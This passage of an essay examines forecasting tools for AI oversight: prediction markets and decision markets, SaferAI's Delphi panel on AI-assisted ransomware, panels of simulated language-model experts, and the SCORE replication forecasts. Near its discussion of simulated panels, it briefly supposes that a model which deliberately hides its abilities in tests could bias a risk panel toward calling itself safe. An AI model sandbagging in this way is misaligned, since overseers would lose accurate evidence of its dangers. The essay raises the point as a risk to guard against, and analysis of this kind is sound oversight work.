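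Economists have long known the cost of this. In a simplified version of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, the public evidence puts an event at 50%. A share $f$ of orders comes from insiders who know the answer, and everyone else buys or sells at random. Someone who sells a "yes" share should then ask how likely the event is, given that somebody wants to buy:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{buy}) = \frac{f + \frac{1-f}{2}}{\left(f + \frac{1-f}{2}\right) + \frac{1-f}{2}} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

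With 10% insiders, a seller has to charge 55 cents to break even, and a buyer can pay no more than 45. With 40% insiders, the prices are 70 and 30. The benefit of having more insiders is that each order moves the estimate by 20 points instead of 5. But an outsider whose own research puts the chance at 60% would buy at 55 cents and not at 70, so the second market loses the information from that research.

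That may be a good trade-off for questions about a release date, which insiders know and outsiders can only guess. It is a worse one for questions about whether a model will cause harm in the world, because nobody knows the answer and outside researchers may understand the danger better than the developer's staff.

The timing of the suspected bets also makes them less useful. If the 13 new wallets did belong to insiders, their bets made the price more accurate less than two days before OpenAI's announcement, and an overseer would need the information weeks earlier. Insiders have reason to wait, because a later bet ties up their money for less time and carries less risk that the plan will change.

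A price can also reveal things that should stay secret. In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) makes this complaint about bets on military operations. American prosecutors have charged a special forces soldier with betting on the raid that captured Venezuela's president, and he has pleaded not guilty. With AI, the secret might be an unpatched weakness in a model's safeguards. The public has a good claim to know if a developer is hiding a failed safety test, but a price jump is a poor way to tell them because it gives no details and nobody can question it.

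The most serious objection is that some insiders control the outcome. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released by Friday trades at 90 cents, so a "no" share costs 10 cents. An engineer who buys $10,000 of "no" shares and then finds a reason to delay the release until Monday makes $90,000. A tester could do the same with a contract on whether a model will fail a safety test, which would corrupt the evidence the contract was supposed to predict. An overseer who wants employees' forecasts would therefore do better to collect them in a private, scored poll that excludes anyone who can decide the outcome.

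### Who decides what happened

Even honest traders forecast how the market will settle the bet rather than the event itself. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three models listed on Kalshi lost because the leading model was not among them. For December, Kalshi will check the Arena leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket will check it at noon, so they could pick different winners if the lead changes in between. If two companies are still tied after Polymarket compares their exact scores, the one that comes first alphabetically wins.

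Traders can read such rules in advance, but the source itself may be open to attack. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could change a site's user-voted rankings if the site lacked bot protection and other defences.

Outcomes that need interpretation cause worse problems. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, the decision can go to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who may have bet on the question themselves. In March 2025, such a vote settled a contract of about $7 million on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes", although the two countries had not signed one. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds.

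Many oversight questions would be harder to rule on than whether two governments have signed a deal. "Did this model substantially help the attackers?" has no leaderboard. Small error rates matter a great deal when the harm is rare. If the event has probability $q$ and the ruling is wrong with probability $e$ either way, an accurate price is

$$p = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

If the true risk of an event is 2% and the market is settled wrongly 5% of the time, the price should be 6.8%, most of which is the chance of a false "yes". If the true risk doubles to 4%, the price rises only to 8.6%. An organiser can reduce such errors by naming an adjudicator who may not trade and who rules on invented cases before the market opens, so that traders can see what would count as a "yes".

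### Why distant prices stay wrong

Suppose a contract pays if AI causes a certain catastrophe within ten years, and the true chance is 2%. "Yes" trades at 10 cents and "no" at 90. The "no" share is worth 98 cents on average when the contract settles, so 90 cents is too low. But a trader who buys it earns an average of 8 cents on 90 over ten years, or less than 0.9% a year. A government bond would pay more, so nobody corrects the price.

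If traders can earn a return $r$ elsewhere and must hold their shares for $T$ years, correcting a price $p$ is unprofitable whenever

$$\frac{q}{(1+r)^T} < p < 1 - \frac{1-q}{(1+r)^T}$$

For a true risk of 2% and an outside return of 4% a year, the range is:

| Time until the contract settles | Prices that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0% to 2.3% |
| 1 year | 1.9% to 5.8% |
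| 3 years | 1.8% to 12.9% |
| 10 years | 1.4% to 33.8% |
| 34 years (to 2060) | 0.5% to 74.2% |

Ten years before a contract settles, a price of 30% is compatible with a true risk of 2%. Nearly all of the range of prices compatible with that risk is above 2%, so long-term contracts on rare harms tend to overstate their probability. Traders can earn more by selling before settlement, but only if other people have corrected the price by then. A platform could pay interest on stakes, which would shrink the range to almost nothing if the interest matched what traders could earn elsewhere.

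Interest can't fix the contract's other defect, which lowers the price. Winners can collect only if they survive, the platform still exists and the currency still has value. If those conditions would hold in only a quarter of the catastrophes the contract covers, a "yes" share on a 2% risk is worth half a cent, even before any discount for time. An overseer who sees a price of 5% can't tell how much each of these errors has contributed.

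More money might improve accuracy on moderately long questions. In Asterisk's analysis, contracts with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy for shorter ones. Only about a quarter of the contracts lasted at least 90 days, and three months is still a short time to learn whether a model is dangerous.

### When the price changes the decision

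All of this assumes that the price doesn't affect the event, but in a market built for oversight it probably would. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new model causes a serious accident this year, and a regulator blocks the release whenever the price is above 10%. The true risk after release is 30%. If traders push the price to 30%, the regulator blocks the model, no accident happens and everyone who bought "yes" loses. If the price falls below 10%, the release goes ahead and "yes" shares become worth 30 cents. The price therefore hovers around 10%, as it would if the true risk were 15% or 60%.

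Hanson's proposal for decision markets, which he developed from the late 1990s, avoids this with conditional bets. One market estimates the chance of an accident if the regulator allows the release, and another estimates it if the regulator demands more safety work first. Once the regulator has chosen, the platform cancels every bet in the market for the rejected option and refunds the traders. In 2000 Hanson proposed running governments this way, which he called futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, and markets would estimate which policies achieve them.

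Refunds create a new problem. Suppose the conditional price of an accident after release is 5%, and one trader knows that the true figure is 30%. The market uses an LMSR with the settings from the intelligence tournament. If the trader buys until the price reaches 30%, the regulator blocks the model and refunds the bets, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader stops at 9.9%, the release goes ahead and the expected profit is

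$$\$25{,}000 \times \left(0.3\ln\frac{0.099}{0.05} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.901}{0.95}\right) \approx \$4{,}200$$

This trader profits by hiding most of the danger. A competitor who wants the model blocked can push the price to 50% and, if the attack succeeds, get all the money back. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved more generally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that when the decision maker takes the option with the best price, traders can profit by misleading the market even if they don't care which option wins.

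Conditional prices can also mislead when every trader is honest. Imagine that half of all new models are sound and half are flawed, and that only the developer's tests can tell them apart. Extra safety work halves the risk of an accident for both kinds:

| | Release now | Release after extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 2% | 1% |
| Flawed model | 20% | 10% |

Traders know that the regulator will see the test results, release sound models at once and demand extra work on flawed ones. They correctly price an accident at 2% if the model comes out now and 10% if it comes out later. The second price is higher because flawed models are the ones released later, but anyone who reads the prices as effects of the decision will conclude that safety work makes an accident five times as likely. Letting people who have seen the test results trade would reduce this bias, because the prices would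 then reflect whether this model is sound or flawed, but it would bring back all the problems with insiders.

### Deciding by lottery

The usual fix is to make some decisions at random. Suppose the regulator uses a lottery, held after trading closes, to pick one decision in 20 and makes that decision by coin toss. Only bets on those decisions count, and the platform refunds the rest. The coin toss doesn't depend on the test results, so the prices in the example become 11% for immediate release and 5.5% for release after extra work, which correctly shows that the work halves the risk.

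The lottery also removes the reason to hide information, because traders can no longer affect which bets count. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that traders have the right incentives if every option has some chance of being chosen and payouts are scaled up for options that are rarely chosen. Here the coin flip leads to immediate release in one case out of 40, so payouts would have to be 40 times as large. The trader who knows the risk is 30% could then expect to earn about $8,100 by moving the price to 30%, compared with $4,200 by stopping at 9.9%.

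The sponsor's expected cost stays the same, but with these LMSR settings, the most it can lose on a question that starts at 50% rises from about $17,000 to $693,000. A developer or competitor with enough at stake in the decision could still find it worth paying to move the price.

A larger difficulty is that the lottery has to be real. One time in 40, the regulator would have to allow a model's immediate release, even if market prices implied a 30% chance of a serious accident. No regulator could defend that, and traders who doubted that it would happen would have no reason to bet. Demand for such markets has been weak even without a lottery. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that the site explored conditional questions, but that the people who might have used the answers never took them up.

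Lotteries are easier to defend when both options are acceptable. A regulator unsure whether models need two more weeks of outside testing could assign the extra weeks at random among those that have already passed the required tests, and let people bet on how many serious flaws users report in the three months after release. The contracts would settle quickly, and the regulator could also compare the two groups of models directly, which might be more informative than the prices.

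## A Delphi panel estimating how far AI helps cyberattackers

In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked a Delphi panel how much more damage criminals would do once their AI could solve harder hacking tasks. A prediction market couldn't settle this question, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without the AI.

### From atomic bombs to ransomware

One of RAND's first Delphi studies was also about an attack that nobody could observe. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who published it in 1963, asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, the organisers passed on facts and considerations that individual experts had raised. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and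 the last from 167 to 360. The attack never happened, so nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower range.

Delphi studies are slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. They also cite an American risk assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, that involved several hundred experts and took multiple years. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.)

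SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends.
2. The experts see one another's answers and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator. They don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to expose missing evidence and different readings of the question.
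3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The organiser combines the second answers.

People asked for a range that is 90% certain to contain the truth tend to make it too narrow. IDEA lets them choose the range first and then say how sure they are, and the organiser can rescale the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 50%, a best guess of 65% and a highest value of 80%, with 60% confidence. To get a range with 80% confidence, the organiser can multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60. The 15 points become 20, so the range becomes 45% to 85%.

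The discussion brings back some of the social pressure that Dalkey and Helmer removed by keeping their experts apart. The private second estimate limits that pressure, because nobody has to change their mind, or refuse to, in front of the group.

### From a hacking test to an attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. The human panel made estimates for only one of them, in which criminal groups of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched web software, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

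The model multiplies the number of groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Attackers have to get through a series of steps, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

To connect these factors to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. They then estimated, for example, how likely the group would be to get its malicious code running if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one.

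The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or in similar studies, and nine accepted. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then took part in a second round. To limit the number of estimates, the researchers left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Superforecasters ran the discussion. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

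### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attacks has no fixed upper limit.

According to the written summary of the discussion, some experts thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, since the criminal service LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The panel also split over whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Many experts felt they could infer very little about that step from a hacking puzzle, so they were partly objecting to the question itself.

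Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some outliers were therefore about as confident as those near the middle. One expert gave a figure a third as high as the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five capability levels.

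The discussion brought the panel's estimates only a little closer together. A measure of spread that Lorenz and Fritz calculated for the same study fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The estimates converged much less than in Dalkey and Helmer's study. The experts may have resisted herding, or they may have found few of the arguments persuasive, and it's impossible to tell which from these figures.

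### How errors multiply

Before the panel met, the researchers had estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They used industry reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the result. Nine steps in the attack can fail, from getting in (60% likely to succeed) and running code (50%) to encrypting the victim's files (80%). Multiplied together, the best estimates give

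$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.064$$

An attempt therefore succeeds about 6.4% of the time. With 10 groups, 200 attempts each and $0.8 million of damage per success, the yearly damage comes to $102 million. The table adds what happens if every factor is at the low or the high end of the researchers' range:

| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
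|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |
| Damage per year | $29,000 | $102m | $16bn |

Nobody believes that every factor is at the same end of its range, but the table shows how quickly ordinary uncertainty about each factor compounds. Overestimating all 12 factors (the nine probabilities and the three others) by 10% each would roughly triple the result, since 1.1 to the power of 12 is about 3.1.

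How bad this gets depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each factor, $k$ the number of factors and $r$ the correlation between any two errors. The error in the logarithm of the total risk $R$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\mathrm{SD}(\ln R) = \sigma\sqrt{k\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr)}$$

Suppose each of the four factors in the table is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is wrong by a factor of about six, and if they are all the same, by a factor of 16. Somebody who generally overrates AI will tend to overrate it in every factor, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

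Murray and colleagues therefore kept each expert's answers together. A computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible damages instead of a single figure.

Since every expert has the same chance of being picked, one person can move the average a long way. If eight experts' answers imply damage of $100 million and the ninth's imply $1 billion, the average is $200 million. If the ninth's imply no damage, the average only falls to $89 million. An expert who wanted to exaggerate a danger could therefore move the average much more than one who wanted to hide it. Using the median would limit the influence of both, but also that of a lone expert who correctly foresaw a catastrophe.

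In the study, the average damage with AI was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of the average. The panel expected damage to rise, and the range of possible damage to widen, as AI becomes more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will let critics find the estimates they disagree with.

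That hope has a precedent. SaferAI's post compares the project to the first probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975 and partly disowned four years later. The study nevertheless found that minor failures contributed more to the risk than the disasters regulators had concentrated on, and the later accident at Three Mile Island began with such failures.

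### Checking an answer that never arrives

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the shortage of data on harm from AI also makes the experts' answers hard to check. Delphi's modest advantage in the laboratory came from questions with known answers, which doesn't show that experts can do the much stranger task of estimating a number of ransomware attacks from a puzzle score.

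The researchers could check part of the no-AI baseline, which implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers assume to be in the business earn as much per head, the world total would be about $600 million. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are close enough to be mildly reassuring, although the figure of 3,000 is a guess. The estimates of what AI adds have not been checked in this way, and SaferAI acknowledges in its post that the models still need validating against real incidents.

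A panel of nine is also small enough for the choice of members to affect the result. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AIs at five skill levels. The panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and one panel was consistently lower, which an organiser who had recruited only one panel could not have known.

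Bigger panels are possible when the questions are easier to answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-round panel of 272 international experts, who rated 24 risks. But a bigger panel doesn't remove errors its members share, and each member can give far less time to a question than SaferAI's nine panelists did.

The organiser makes many decisions that no expert votes on. For example, Murray and colleagues defined the AI of late 2025 on BountyBench using the best published agent, which had found five of the flaws. They had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and the ranks of the five it solved (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41) add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105 and those of the 15 easiest to 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve the easiest 14, although it had solved only two of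 them.

A question's wording can matter even more. The briefing for the ransom question listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Panellists would start from $550,000 if they took the question to be about payments, or from 30% of that, $165,000, if they took it to be about all successful attacks. Lorenz and Fritz found this ambiguity only because their simulated language-model panellists mostly started from the lower figure and ended up with estimates far below those of the humans.

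In the comments on SaferAI's post, one critic disputed the model itself, arguing that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Criminals would launch more attacks if attacks became more profitable, and companies would spend more on defence if losses mounted. A model that multiplies separate factors and holds defences fixed leaves out both effects. The critic also objected to the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but would disagree about the total, the critic reasoned, they must disagree with the organiser's model, and the method hides that disagreement.

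Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. Each expert might imagine a different attack if asked for a total. He cited a textbook whose evidence favours breaking estimates into parts, but acknowledged that the studies were old. A total also wouldn't show defenders where the added risk comes from. But he conceded that multiplying the answers could cancel any accuracy gained from asking narrow questions.

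The critic seems right that agreement on the parts is no evidence for the total. Asking experts to estimate both the parts and the total would help, and Krys said SaferAI would like to do so but had lacked the time and money. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did ask respondents about a large outcome, the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled on the assumption that AI able to help with such attacks was widely available. That sample was small too. But if nine experts have spent weeks on a scenario, asking them for one more number would add little work. A large gap between their total and the model's would show that one of them is missing something.

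### Weighting experts by their record

Some organisers test their experts on other questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, set out the best-known method in 1991. It uses seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45%, between the middle and high values 45%, and above the high value 5%.

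Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If $n$ is the number of seed questions, $s_i$ the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and $p_i$ the share that should have, the score is approximately

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

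| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow and missed six answers out of ten. Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. But calibration usually affects the weight more. Even if B's information score were four times A's, A would get almost 100 times B's weight. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

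Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions addresses the objection that agreement can be mistaken for accuracy, because an expert can't earn weight by agreeing with the others. It also makes manipulation harder, although an expert could answer the seed questions honestly and lie about the rest.

The weights are sensitive to individual answers when there are few seed questions. If two more of the ten answers had fallen outside A's range, one on each side, A's score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.31. Weighting may also make little difference to the panel's estimate. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method in a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz found that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted median.

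Finding seed questions that resemble the real one is harder. An expert who knows how many victims a ransomware group named last quarter may not know how much a better AI would help that group. A closer match would be a question about the results of an unpublished trial in which testers attack a practice network with and without AI help. A few such trials could provide seed questions for a series of panels. Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight, as any organiser without good seed questions would have to.

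### Panels made of language models

Human panels take eight weeks per scenario, which is too slow to keep up with the release of new AI models. Murray and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the effect of AI in all nine scenarios. They gave it five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. They used a single round because further rounds hadn't noticeably improved the estimates. A human expert then checked for implausible values.

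On the one scenario that humans had also estimated, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). Although the two panels agreed closely on most individual questions, the human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

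The simulated panel also produced some odd results. In two scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage, AI at its late-2025 level appeared to reduce the risk. Part of the reason was that Claude expected clumsy AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. But part was the shape of its ranges. For quantities, the researchers' method takes the mean to be

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the distribution and $m$ is the most likely value. With ends of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the ends to 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The risk drops by about a quarter although the best guess hasn't changed.

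Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Fritz also co-authored the December 2025 risk models, so the two projects aren't fully independent. Each panel has five simulated experts, with another language model as the organiser. Since nobody knows the true answers to the risk questions, the researchers looked for tests that a reliable panel ought to pass.

The researchers first hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the other agents' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The panels became much less accurate when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so they were using the information they had. But the panels' ranges were too narrow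 and contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time.

This test has the same weakness as a poor seed question. It shows that language models can predict benchmark scores, but the dispute is about what those scores imply for attacks.

For that step, the simulated panels can only be compared with human panels. On the malware questions from SaferAI's earlier study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, much less than the two human panels differed from each other, while Claude Opus 4.1's differed from the same human panel by 12.8 points. On the ransomware scenario, both simulated panels gave probabilities close to the humans', but Claude's gave higher estimates than the humans for the number of groups and attempts with the most capable AI. SaferAI's simulated panel, which also used a Claude model, had erred in the opposite direction. For the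 ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

All the panels agreed most about cases near known baselines and least about distant or extreme ones, where an overseer most needs a panel.

### One judge in five roles

Simulated experts played by the same model tend to give similar estimates. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the panellists had read the summary, the roles differed by 0.5 points and the models by 4.4. Replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by no more than 3 points on average. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that disagreement between models, and between first-round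 answers, is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread of a panel's final answers.

Different models may still share errors, because they learn from many of the same reports. They may also share errors with the system under assessment. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulated expert and the model whose Cybench score defined the AI of late 2025. If a model has a hacking skill that testers failed to bring out, its benchmark score will be too low. If the model's own risk estimates also fail to account for that skill, they will be too low as well, and the two errors will look like independent confirmation that the model is safe. A model that deliberately hid its abilities in tests could bias the panel in the same direction. Neither study found evidence of that, and the human experts may simply have overestimated the risk. But if the simulated panel's lower totals are the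 wrong ones, they understate the risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

Simulated panels are safer as a supplement to human experts. They can test a questionnaire before experts see it, which would have caught the ambiguous ransom question for a few dollars. They can also show how much new evidence matters. When Lorenz and Fritz gave ice-sheet measurements released since the human study to GPT-5.1's panel, its median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. An overseer relying on simulated panels for risk estimates should at least use models from several developers and give human experts a random sample of the same questions. SaferAI has compared humans and language models on only one of its nine scenarios, and the totals for the other eight are based on the language model alone.

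## Judging research claims: group discussion and markets on the same papers

Nobody can check SaferAI's estimates of future attacks. An overseer could check most of a developer's claims about its model, but checking them all would take too long. Scientists have the same problem with published findings. The standard check is a replication, which tests the same question on new data, but most researchers would rather spend the time and money on their own work.

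In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA began SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme to test whether people or machines could predict the results of replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (April 2026) reported that researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, meaning that the new data gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

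Two teams predicted results for the same 3,000 or so social science papers. One team, repliCATS, used small discussion groups, and the other, Replication Markets, used surveys and trading. The two projects are the closest test so far of how well groups judge claims that take a lot of work to check.

Forecasters got the overall replication rate right but found it harder to tell which papers would fail. Before the first round, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*) asked 226 forecasters what share of the findings would replicate, and their average answer was 49%. This is less impressive than it looks, because earlier replication projects had found similar rates.

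### Discussing papers and betting on them

The discussion groups used the IDEA protocol, as SaferAI's panel did. Members privately estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, discussed the claim, and then privately estimated again. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that groups typically had four to seven members. In workshops they took just under 30 minutes per claim on average, or about two and a half person-hours for a group of five. Most participants were paid little or nothing. Over 18 months, 550 people assessed the 3,000 claims and wrote more than 46,000 justifications, about 15 per claim. The groups assessed a third of the claims at three large workshops and much of the rest online, where people in distant time zones could only exchange comments over several days.

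Replication Markets ran ten monthly rounds of about 300 claims each. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that each round began with a week of surveys, in which people gave probabilities for batches of ten claims. Two weeks of trading followed. Traders received 300 points a round, plus up to 30% more for regular participation, and traded with an automated LMSR market maker.

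The organisers set each starting price from the original study's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less started at 80%, those between 0.001 and 0.01 at 40%, and the rest at 30%. Raising one price from 40% to 50% took about 26 points under the market's settings, so a trader with 300 points could make only about 11 such corrections among 300 claims.

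A contract paid out only if somebody ran a replication of the claim. The organisers expected to settle about ten claims per round and set aside roughly $900 in prizes for each. Traders didn't know which claims would be chosen, so they had a reason to take every claim seriously. Decision markets need the same kind of lottery, but it was easy to defend here because choosing a paper for replication harms nobody.

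*What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* is by a trader who skimmed 2,578 papers, at about two and a half minutes each, and finished first in six of the ten market rounds. The prizes came to about $200,000, or roughly $67 per claim.

### Paying people before anyone knows the answer

The organisers paid survey prizes monthly, long before the replications were finished. In each batch, the four top-ranked forecasters won $80, $40, $20 and $20. The organisers ranked forecasters by surrogate scoring, which replaces the unknown result with a stand-in built from other people's forecasts and then corrects for how often the stand-in is likely to be wrong.

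In the simplest case, the stand-in $z$ is wrong with probability $e$ whether or not the claim would replicate. If $S(p, z)$ is the ordinary Brier score of a forecast $p$, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{S}(p,z) = \frac{(1-e)\,S(p,z) - e\,S(p,1-z)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim an 80% chance of replicating, and the stand-in is wrong 30% of the time. The ordinary score would be 0.04 if the claim replicated and 0.64 if it failed. The corrected score is −0.41 when the stand-in is "replicates" and 1.09 when it is "fails". If the claim would replicate, the stand-in is right 70% of the time, so the expected corrected score is 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.04, the same as the ordinary score from the true result.

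An overseer might want to use this method on long-run questions. Its weak point is $e$, which the organiser has to estimate from the forecasts themselves. If most forecasters share a mistake, the stand-in will contain it too, and the people who made it will get the best scores. The organisers could eventually compare the forecasts on SCORE's papers with real replications, but they could not make such a check on a question about AI catastrophe. Paying only the top four also gives people a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

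### What AUC measures

SCORE reported two measures of success. Classification accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it is above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that failed. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

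The name comes from a graph in which the cut-off for predicting success falls step by step from a forecast of 100% to zero. Each point plots the share of successful findings at or above the cut-off against the share of failed findings at or above it. The area under the resulting curve equals the probability just described.

For example, suppose three findings that replicated had forecasts of 80%, 60% and 55%, and two that failed had forecasts of 70% and 40%. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher forecast in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Classification accuracy is 80%, because only the 70% forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. If all five forecasts were 25 points lower, accuracy would drop to 60% but the AUC would still be 0.67.

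AUC is therefore the better measure when an overseer is deciding which claims to check first, since that depends only on how the claims are ranked. A high AUC does not mean that a claim rated at 90% has a 90% chance of being true.

### Two methods, 37 replications

The teams' joint paper, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, scored them on 37 independent replications:

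| | repliCATS (discussion) | Replication Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) |
| Median classification accuracy (range) | 68% (59 to 78%) | 73% (68 to 76%) |

The results are ranges because each team turned its raw answers into forecasts in several ways. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset, for instance, includes 38 methods of combining the groups' estimates.

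The programme's announcement gave higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it used each team's best-performing method instead of the median. It also seems to have switched them, giving 76% for repliCATS and 78% for the markets, while in the paper 78% is the top of repliCATS's range and 76% is the top of the markets'. The medians are a fairer guide to what an overseer could expect, because nobody knew beforehand which method would do best on these 37 claims, and the best result of many is usually partly due to luck.

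The median accuracies correspond to 25 of 37 claims judged correctly for discussion and 27 for markets, so markets lead by two claims. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 51 to 80% for discussion and 57 to 85% for markets. Both methods judged the same claims, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to show that markets are more accurate. If the two methods disagreed on ten claims and the markets were right about six of them, ten coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven three times out of four.

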